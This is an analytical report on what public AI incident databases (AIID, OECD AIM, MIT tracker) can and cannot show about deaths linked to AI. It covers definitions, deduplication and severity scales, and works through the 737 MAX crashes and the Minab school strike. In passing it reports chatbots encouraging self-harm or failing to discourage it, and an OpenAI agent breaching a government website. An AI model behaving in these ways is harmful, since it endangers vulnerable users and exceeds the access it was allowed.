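# What AI incident databases show about whether deadly AI failures are increasing

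## How the two databases collect and classify harm

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an artificial intelligence system is linked to harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a welfare algorithm wrongly accusing families of fraud. The two main ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The AIID's human editors work from reports that people send in, while AIM uses software to select and label news stories. Both databases draw mostly on journalism and have grown steeply. Whether they support the claim that AI failures are killing more people depends a good deal on which events each one includes and how it records deaths.

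### What counts as an incident

The AIID goes back to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020). Sean McGregor modeled it on commercial aviation, where investigators file accidents and near-accidents in a shared database. He credited that practice with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He also borrowed from cybersecurity's list of known software flaws, which gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. He mainly wanted engineers to be able to learn from past failures. For example, an engineer about to launch a translation feature could look up how earlier ones had gone wrong. He also hoped researchers would use the records to track how often certain kinds of incident happen, which is much harder.

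*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the AIID editors' working definition of an incident, which is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". An accusation in a lawsuit is enough for a harm to count as "alleged". A system is "implicated" if someone has reported that it was involved, even if nobody has shown that it caused the harm. "Near harm" includes events where luck prevented the damage, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8). The definition excludes risks with no event attached. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explained that reports of such risks had piled up in the review queue in the two years after the database's launch. Editors now file them separately as "issues".

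The AIM came out of an OECD expert group on AI incidents, which also worked on the official definitions. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. The harm can be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't is a hazard, and so is a near miss. Uber's cars running red lights therefore counts as an incident in the AIID but a hazard under the OECD's scheme.

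The OECD's rule is therefore stricter about whether harm happened, but not strict about its cause. It includes harm that AI led to "indirectly", which covers a lot, and harm from the "use" of AI, which includes deliberate misuse. The AIID also includes cases where the technology worked as designed and a person used it to do harm, as with deepfakes. Both databases contain more than AI failures in the ordinary sense, so anyone counting failures has to separate them from the other cases.

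### One news story, two routes

Suppose a driverless taxi hits and kills a cyclist. A dozen outlets cover the death, and three months later the family sues.

The AIID records an incident only if someone notices it and submits a link to an article through a form. The database stores the article's title, source, author and publication date, along with the date of the incident. An editor reviews the submission and either attaches it to an incident already on file or opens a new incident with its own number. Later articles about the same incident, such as a story about a lawsuit, go under the same number. When McGregor wrote his paper, Incident 3, which covers the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, already had 18 reports. By 2024 the AIID had more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 reports. Heavy coverage of one event adds reports without adding incidents, which is probably the best thing about the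 design.

The AIID's editors must decide what counts as one incident, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that some of these decisions are awkward. The database records the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which harmed thousands of families over years, as one incident. Some car crashes have their own entries, but another entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes because the reporting grouped them together. A single entry can therefore represent one death, many deaths or none.

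The AIM needs no contributor. The following steps come from the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and apply to entries since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with topics. The AIM retrieves events with AI-related tags such as "self-driving car" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
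2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the event summaries and throws out what looks irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then do the same for each article's text, and the majority wins. If they label two of an incident's three articles as hazards, the whole event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the country, harm type, severity and other fields. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which the system chooses by the outlets' national rankings.
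5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD says in one place that the AIM records about 10 incidents and hazards a day and in another about 30, without explaining the difference. It also says that it does not verify the underlying news reports. Before November 2024 the AIM used older machine-learning methods, and the OECD is still relabelling that material, so for now the counts from before and after that date are not fully comparable.

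The AIM would very likely record the cyclist's death, but it gathers articles about an event for only four days. The lawsuit comes three months after that window closes, and the OECD warns that late articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The merging step could still catch the duplicate, but it seems to miss many. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIM for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite reports (news items about a general pattern or risk, recorded as if they were single events).

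The same question produced 12 matches in the AIID for 2025, but only six were individual cases. Three others were composite reports and three were safety tests of chatbots. Chatbots and suicide may be close to a worst case for duplication, since each death can lead to months of news about lawsuits. Even so, the drop from 77 to three in AIM means that its raw total is closer to a count of news events than a count of harmful events.

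Merging records afterwards helps, but it means choosing which error to prefer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that pooled the AIID, the AIM and a third repository called AIAAIC, adopted the AIID's principle that one harmful event or continuous episode is one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. The study used a language model to match records, with instructions to keep them separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid losing incidents, but it also raises the total.

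### How a death gets recorded

Both databases are made up of entries, which may or may not involve a death. In the AIID, the most careful labels come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes CSET's framework, which divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material harm that a third party can observe and verify, such as injury, death, financial loss or a wrecked car. Intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or a damaged reputation, mostly can't be observed directly. CSET separates the two because people agree far more often about whether tangible harm, such as a death, took place.

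Linking a harm to AI is the hard part. CSET requires a clear chain of events in which the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour, so an AI that was merely part of a system that did damage doesn't qualify. Many AIID incidents fail this test. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of 28 annotated incidents in transport and storage meet CSET's definition of AI harm, but only 7 of 15 in health and social work do. In the cyclist's case, crash investigators might be able to determine whether the AI caused the harm. For a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, someone would have to establish that the person would otherwise have lived, and Paeth and colleagues concede that such questions may be impossible to answer.

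People have also annotated only a fraction of the entries. CSET's first edition covered 100 incidents and marked 8 of them as involving loss of life, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Its severity scale can't be used to count deaths because "severe" covers both people who were killed and people who were almost killed. By 2024 the second edition, with two annotators per incident, covered 214 of the database's 750-odd incidents. The database has roughly doubled since then.

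The AIM has a "Physical (death)" harm label that users can filter by. But the language model generates an entry's labels when the entry is first published. If a cyclist survived a crash but died in hospital ten days later, the entry could still describe an injury unless the later coverage created a second entry. The label also doesn't record the number of deaths, so an entry about one death looks the same in the filter as an entry about two hundred. And because the OECD's definition includes indirect harm, the label does not establish that an AI system killed anyone.

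Perset and Aranda's paper contains two further draft definitions. A *serious AI incident* is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to the death of a person or to serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, so it need not be fatal. An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This definition sets no minimum number of deaths. An air crash that killed 150 people in a large country might not qualify, while a long failure of a regional power grid might qualify with no deaths at all. The OECD's categories therefore don't show whether AI has already been involved in an event with at least 100 deaths.

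### The MIT tracker's severity ratings

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has a numerical severity scale, which is a better measure. It applies a language model to AIID entries, including the majority that CSET's annotators never reached. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method. One call to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarises the reports on an incident, identifies the harms and classifies the risk. A separate call rates the severity of each harm from 1 to 5, using only the structured list of harms, because Simon Mylius found that commentary in the news reports was misleading the model. Five of the ten harm categories cover material damage: physical harm to people, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are toxic content, unequal treatment of groups, and harm to privacy, civil rights or democratic norms. The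 MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page now lists 13 categories, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, published physical-harm thresholds for a version of this scale that it used in an expert survey:

| Level | Physical harm |
|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no loss of life |
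| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026), the survey's report, says that the team adapted the levels from CSET and Mylius. The only threshold change it describes concerns financial loss, so the tracker's own cut-offs for physical harm are probably the same or close. If so, a death moves an entry from level 2 to level 3, and the hundredth moves it to level 4. The word "casualties" is ambiguous here, since it often includes the injured. The bands are also wide. Level 3 treats one death like 99, so a chart of level-3 entries over time could stay flat while deaths rose, or the reverse.

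Mylius reported that in spot-checks, roughly 20% of severity ratings differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points, and a few differed by much more. The differences were more common in qualitative categories than in numerical ones, which is mildly reassuring for physical harm. But a single point can separate a non-fatal incident from a fatal one, or a handful of deaths from a hundred.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, lists 1,600 classified incidents and states that no systematic validation study has been completed. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two reviewers independently rated ten incidents, then discussed them to reach a consensus, which the team compared with the ratings of eight language models. The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and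 it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On harm severity, the two reviewers scored 0.31 with each other, which is conventionally called "fair". Several models matched or beat that score against the consensus, and the tracker's harm page now describes the tool as comparable to a second expert. That seems to be true, but 0.31 is a low standard to meet. The score also pools all ten harm categories, so agreement on physical harm alone could be much better or worse.

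The tracker also has three severity columns for every type of harm: direct, indirect, and inferred from the incident's description. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) found these columns in the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which had 1,498 incidents. To find an event with 100 deaths, a reader would have to open each entry at level 4 for physical harm, check which column the rating came from, and read the news reports underneath.

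## Growth in reported incidents and the limits of counting news

The counts in both databases have risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, takes its main incident figures from the AIID and reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites an earlier edition's figure of 149 for 2023. The annual count therefore grew 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. It had stayed below 100 until 2022. By September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed Incident 1697.

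The AIM's numbers are larger. It added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, and Stanford HAI found a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. These figures exclude hazards. In spring 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page listed about 19,565 entries on 2 December, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier. That is roughly 29 new entries a day, close to the higher of the OECD's two published averages.

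More than a third of the AIM's total consists of events in which no harm had happened yet. Of the nine newest entries on 2 December, three were incidents and six were hazards. Five of the hazards were warnings or advice from public figures or government agencies, and one of those, Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, was labelled "Physical (death)". Anyone who filters the AIM for deaths therefore has to remove the hazards first.

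### What grew and what fell

Most of the growth came from malicious use of AI, mainly scams and disinformation. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) used Simon Mylius's language-model tool to sort the AIID's incidents by type. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other type. Incidents arising from how people interact with AI, including chatbot-induced delusions, also rose, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined.

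The AIID's latest roundup shows a similar mix. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026:

| Theme | Incidents added |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political influence operations | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
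| Privacy, reputation and other synthetic media | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector decisions, policing and military targeting | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Scams and fake videos mostly harm people's finances or reputations. Deaths seem most likely in two groups, chatbots and physical systems, which make up 29 of the 148, or about a fifth. Military targeting is in another group and could add to that. So deepfakes alone could keep the AIID's total growing at 55% a year with no change in the number of deaths.

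The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the AIM's media reports into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some decline. Because these are shares, a declining theme may still have more incidents than before.

### Three causes of a rising count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. The amount of use in which a harm could occur is called exposure, and harm divided by exposure is the harm rate. Put as a formula:

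recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

The AIID's count in 2025 was about 2.4 times its count in 2023. Assuming the share of harms recorded stayed the same, the harm rate fell by about a fifth if exposure tripled and rose by about a fifth if exposure doubled. If exposure doubled and journalists and editors also caught a fifth more of the harms, the harm rate hardly changed. All three scenarios produce the same 362 incidents, and nothing in the database helps to choose between them.

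People who work on these databases accept this. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident databases can't measure risk without further data on how common the systems are and how often people report incidents. Their co-authors include Mylius and Sean McGregor, whose 2020 paper introduced the AIID.

Williams and Scurrell take the same figures as a sign that AI deployment is outpacing efforts to make it safe. That may well be true, but the figures don't show it, since they measure neither deployment nor safety work. Williams and Scurrell also present the figures under the heading of accelerating harm, although the growth isn't accelerating in percentage terms.

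### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD has tried one correction, dividing the AIM's incidents by all the AI-related news events its system detects. In a talk at AAAI, a large AI conference, the OECD (2026) team reported that the number of incidents was rising while this ratio stayed stable. The OECD goes further on the AIM's front page, saying that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

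The rise in the AIM seems to come more from the large growth in AI news of every kind than from journalists' growing interest in stories about AI going wrong. Growing interest should have increased incidents' share of AI news, but that share hasn't grown.

This share is a poor measure of danger because its denominator is the amount of AI news, not the amount of AI use. AI news includes product launches, share prices, funding rounds and speeches. If harmful events doubled while total AI news tripled, the share would fall by a third. The share could also rise while each conversation became safer, if a billion people took up a chatbot and reporters lost interest in writing about it. News volume probably follows use loosely, which makes the ratio slightly better than a raw count, but it is not a harm rate. The OECD's subtitle for the AIM, "Automated media discourse monitor", seems accurate.

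### Six filters between a harm and an entry

The share of harms that reach a database varies greatly by type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to be included. The table applies them to two invented deaths, one in which a robotaxi hits a pedestrian in San Francisco and one in which hospital software in a small non-English-speaking country wrongly ranks a very ill patient as low priority.

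| Filter | What has to happen | Robotaxi death | Hospital death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | Witnesses see the crash | The patient was already ill, so the death looks natural |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | The car has no driver | The family doesn't know the software exists |
| Recording | Someone makes a record that survives | Police reports and vehicle logs | A death certificate that names the disease |
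| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who will report it | Regulators and reporters ask for it | The hospital has no reason to publish it |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Dozens of articles in English | One local article at most |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | Clearly | Arguably, since a doctor made the final decision |

An event must pass all six filters to be recorded, so the probabilities multiply. If it has a 90% chance of passing each filter, it has about a 53% chance of passing all six. At 50% each, the chance is under 2%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a moderate disadvantage at every stage can leave a whole class of harm almost entirely unrecorded.

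Mengesha and colleagues say a fatal robotaxi collision under regulatory investigation is among the events most likely to enter a database. Slow, diffuse harm to people with few resources is among the least likely. An example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where no journalist reports it. Deaths are sudden, most countries register them, and police or coroners often investigate the unusual ones, so a database of news reports probably catches a larger share of AI-related deaths than of AI-related discrimination. But a hospital patient's death is still less likely to be recorded than a pedestrian's, mostly because of differences in attribution, language and press interest.

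The AIID also draws on a narrower set of sources than its size suggests. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Stanford HAI warns that the database leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents.

Filters can also loosen over time, which distorts a trend more than a steady bias does. After the first lawsuits over chatbots and suicide made headlines, families and their lawyers had a reason to search a dead person's chat history. An identical death in 2023 might have been recorded as a suicide with no mention of AI. Recorded chatbot deaths could therefore rise for some years even if the real number stayed flat, although nobody knows how large this effect is.

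### How the databases' own work shapes the series

Some of the growth depends on what editors decide to look for. In 2026 Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election. He began reading the local coverage more closely, then searched earlier coverage for cases that had received little or no attention abroad. Fifteen of the 148 incidents in the Atherton roundup concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, including 14 of the 25 in the political group. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place or period. His search also suggests that many more incidents have been reported in the local press of countries where nobody has looked.

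The same batch includes many older incidents that the AIID added long after they happened. By the dates in Atherton's list, only 56 of the 148 incidents took place between May and July 2026. For robotaxis and other physical systems the figure is four out of 18, and for chatbots it is one out of 11. Someone who counted chatbot incidents by the date the AIID added them would see a surge in mid-2026, though most of those incidents happened in 2025. More than three years after the February 2023 earthquake in southern Turkey, the AIID added an entry on Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

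Counting by the date of the event avoids that mistake but always undercounts recent years at first, because some incidents are added later. Forty-one of the newly added incidents date from 2025, which raises that year's count from the 362 that Stanford HAI published to more than 400. The declines reported for two types of incident in 2025 are uncertain for the same reason. Nine of the 41 involve errors in court filings and other formal documents, and some of these might belong under misinformation, one of those two types.

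The AIM has roughly the opposite problem, since its four-day window tends to turn late coverage into new entries with new dates. In November 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. The OECD page lists the announcement as an incident dated 10 November, on the grounds that the breach had already happened and caused harm. Lawsuits, verdicts, anniversaries and new laws can produce similar entries, so one event may add to the AIM's count for years.

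Composite reports also distort incident counts. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry that covers a year of deepfakes around the world and reports that their volume grew by nearly 900%. It counts the same as an entry about one fake photo of one actress. A composite report inflates the number of events and hides the number of victims.

The AIM switched to language models in November 2024, so any comparison of 2022 with 2025 spans a change in method. The new models may detect more harms than the old software did, or fewer. The OECD is also still relabelling older records, so some of the roughly 5,000 entries that the AIM gained between spring and December 2026 may be older events that were relabelled.

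Mengesha and colleagues partly defend the use of trends, arguing that a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. A database that always misses nine harms in ten can still show whether harm is rising. This is correct, and a good reason to keep the data. But it requires the bias to stay constant, and the classifier, the editors' searches and the amount of press attention have all changed within about three years. Stanford HAI prefers the AIID as its main source because of its reliability and stable records. That reasoning is fair for the individual records but less so for the yearly totals.

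### The case for news

Atherton doesn't dispute most of this. He told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI, that journalists cover only some incidents, and that not all the incidents they do cover reach the database. He still maintains that, for now, news is one of the best public sources on AI's harms.

It is hard to name a better source than news reports that covers every kind of AI. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different bodies, none of which must combine or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers and the most serious incidents, and the reports are not made public. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similar. Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports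 as of May 2026. Self-driving cars are the main exception to this lack of data, because US regulators require companies to report crashes.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest treating the databases as a lower bound on most kinds of harm, even allowing for some duplicates. A lower bound works well for establishing whether a certain kind of event, such as one with 100 deaths, has ever occurred, provided someone checks the entry. It is much less useful for judging whether such events are becoming more common, since the count can rise simply because more people are looking.

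## What the records show about deaths

Scams and deepfakes account for most of the growth in reported incidents, so deaths need a separate count. Three tools appear able to produce a yearly total: the AIID's downloadable data, the AIM's "Physical (death)" filter and the MIT tracker's ratings of physical harm.

Each source measures something slightly different. The AIID often gives the number of dead in an entry's written description, so someone would have to extract it by reading the descriptions. Neither the AIM's death label nor the MIT tracker's wide severity bands show how many people died. A chart based on any of these sources might still be useful, but someone would have to check the fatal entries (those that report at least one death, whether or not AI caused it) before treating the chart as a record of how many people AI has killed.

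### Six fatal entries from one batch

The 148 incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026 are a convenient sample for such a check. Among the first 122 of them, Incidents 1471 to 1592, six of the titles listed by Atherton report a death and link it to AI:

| Incident | Date of event | Death or deaths | AI's reported part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1491 | 19 February 2025 | Homicide in Readfield, Maine | ChatGPT use cited in a delusional state before the attack |
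| 1535 | 2 July 2025 | Suicide of a web developer in Montreal | OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in earlier ChatGPT conversations |
| 1492 | 28 February 2026 | US strike on a school in Minab, Iran | Targeting software reportedly implicated |
| 1488 | 16 April 2026 | Killing of doctoral students in Florida | ChatGPT consulted about hiding bodies |
| 1591 | 15 June 2026 | Suicide of a teenager in Laredo, Texas | An apparently AI-generated video allegedly contributed |
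| 1552 | None given | Crash at a home in Texas | Tesla driver said driver assistance was on |

The five dated events span 16 months, and only the Laredo suicide happened between May and July 2026. The batch therefore can't serve as a count of deaths in those three months.

AI's role also varies widely. In the Florida case, someone reportedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of bodies, which might have helped conceal the killings but wouldn't have caused them. In the Montreal case, a company is accused of failing to step in. The Texas crash entry rests on the driver's statement, and the driver had an obvious reason to blame the car. All six belong in a database of events where AI is "implicated", but none of the titles shows that the person would have lived without the AI.

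Other entries are borderline. Incident 1487 concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped to plan, though the entry's title doesn't mention any deaths. In Incident 1543, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Counting that incident as fatal would require evidence that the delay caused a death.

The third, Incident 1546, could add more deaths to the count than all the others combined. It covers Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey, where the February 2023 earthquake killed tens of thousands of people. Google's system didn't cause any of those deaths, but better warnings might have prevented some of them. Nobody can tell how many from a database entry, and a careless count could add either zero or the whole death toll.

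A keyword search would also pick up Incident 1550 by mistake, in which an apparently AI-generated poster falsely declared an Indian actor dead. It might count Minab twice, because Incident 1493 covers two chatbots that misidentified a genuine photo of the graves. The remaining 26 entries in the batch include one in the chatbot group and two in the physical-systems group, so the full total could be a little higher than six.

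Minab is one of these six fatal entries but accounts for nearly all of the deaths. The AIID reports at least 150 people killed there, while the other five titles imply at least six deaths in total. A yearly death toll would therefore depend heavily on how its compiler treated a few very large events.

### Vehicles, chatbots and weapons

Most of these deaths fall into three groups: vehicle crashes, suicides and killings linked to chatbots, and military strikes. The AIID has covered vehicle crashes the longest, with entries on fatal Tesla Autopilot crashes going back to 2016. Deaths linked to ChatGPT are a newer type because OpenAI released it only in late 2022.

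Military deaths linked to AI also predate Minab. Airwars, a non-profit that investigates civilian deaths in war, describes US strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed up to three civilians. A senior official at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, said afterwards that machine-learning algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

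The range of fatal entries has clearly widened. It is harder to say whether chatbots now make up a larger share of them than cars. Three of the six entries in the table involve ChatGPT and one involves a car, but that ratio could easily have resulted from which backlogged incidents the editors chose to add.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

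Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep. On each flight the left sensor gave a false high reading, about 20 degrees above the right one on the Lion Air plane and about 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian plane. In response, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. Ethiopian investigators, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*, named the repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause of the second crash.

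The AIID lists the Ethiopian crash as a "variant" of the Lion Air crash, meaning a later event with the same causes, harms and system. It still marks the variant "unreviewed". The main description includes only the 189 Lion Air deaths, so a total based on the descriptions would leave out the 157 deaths in the Ethiopian crash.

The OECD AIM entry *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* has the correct total of 346 deaths, but its date is wrong for counting deaths by year. The date comes from news coverage in 2020, when regulators were preparing to test Boeing's changes. A chart based on it would place all the deaths in a year when the plane was still grounded.

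The two databases also differ on whether MCAS was AI. CSET's annotators wrote in the AIID that it was unclear whether the software used machine learning or just "sophisticated rules". The AIM's language model classified it as AI because it made automated decisions from sensor data, a criterion that an ordinary autopilot would also meet. According to the investigators, MCAS switched on when the plane's angle of attack passed a threshold. That sounds much more like a fixed rule than something learned from data, so the annotators were right to have doubts.

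### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and has identified all of them by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. In April, a local prosecutor lowered Iran's earlier figure of 168 to 156, and a UN fact-finding mission later also counted 157 dead.

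The UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That would rule out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the naval base next door. The US government rejected the mission's report, but a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible, according to *When Intelligence Fails* in the legal publication Just Security.

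There is strong evidence that outdated data led to the strike. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, it was fenced off, public entrances were opened and its walls were painted blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still coded it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that code to create the strike coordinates without checking whether it was current.

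One analyst had noticed the change and written a note about it in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The note was in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the people planning the strike never saw it.

#### What the software did

The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the US company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The system can then suggest targets, weapons and the units best placed to strike, and officers select from these on a screen. In late 2024 the military added Anthropic's language model Claude, which helped commanders generate and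 rank lists of targets.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither report shows that Claude picked the school.

In March, officials mostly ruled out AI, telling The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blaming human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. It suggests that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos.

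Later reports described a larger role for the software. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press coverage, Pentagon investigators in September listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data, but Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

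In October, Bloomberg's sources described a more direct link, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, and retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

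These later accounts come from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm them. It had still not released its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

#### Whether the strike needed AI

CSET's test for AI harm is whether the harm would have happened without the AI's behaviour. This strike could have, because the false label was in the intelligence database before Maven used it, and militaries made similar mistakes long before they had such software. Just Security points to the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly involved an outdated map. Lawfare, another legal publication, lists two later mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed 10 civilians in 2021.

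The best argument on the other side is that a slower campaign might not have reached this building on the first day, or might have given someone time to look at a recent photo. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven reportedly cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this type of error.

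People had also weakened the checks that could have caught the mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* notes that the US military had previously improved its procedures, partly by using teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of a target. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the school. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and other decisions about the team's role.

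Based on the public evidence, the wrong label seems to have been the main cause, and Maven seems to have passed it on. Just Security suggests that software in this position may give old data "a false aura of analytical confidence". If Maven did this, it contributed to the deaths, but that would not show that the school would have been safe without it.

### How the databases recorded Minab

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* reports at least 150 civilians killed, lists Maven and Claude as "alleged implicated" systems and mentions the possible use of outdated target data. The MIT tracker's automated labels on the same page are less cautious. They give AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk, although nobody has publicly shown that Maven malfunctioned. The 737 MAX entry has the same labels.

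*AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, an entry in the OECD's AIM, contradicted itself. As of 19 March 2026, it stated that an AI system, reportedly Claude, had caused an error that killed 165–180 civilians, and its harm label was "Physical (death)". Yet its severity label was "AI hazard", and the explanation below that label stated that no direct harm had occurred.

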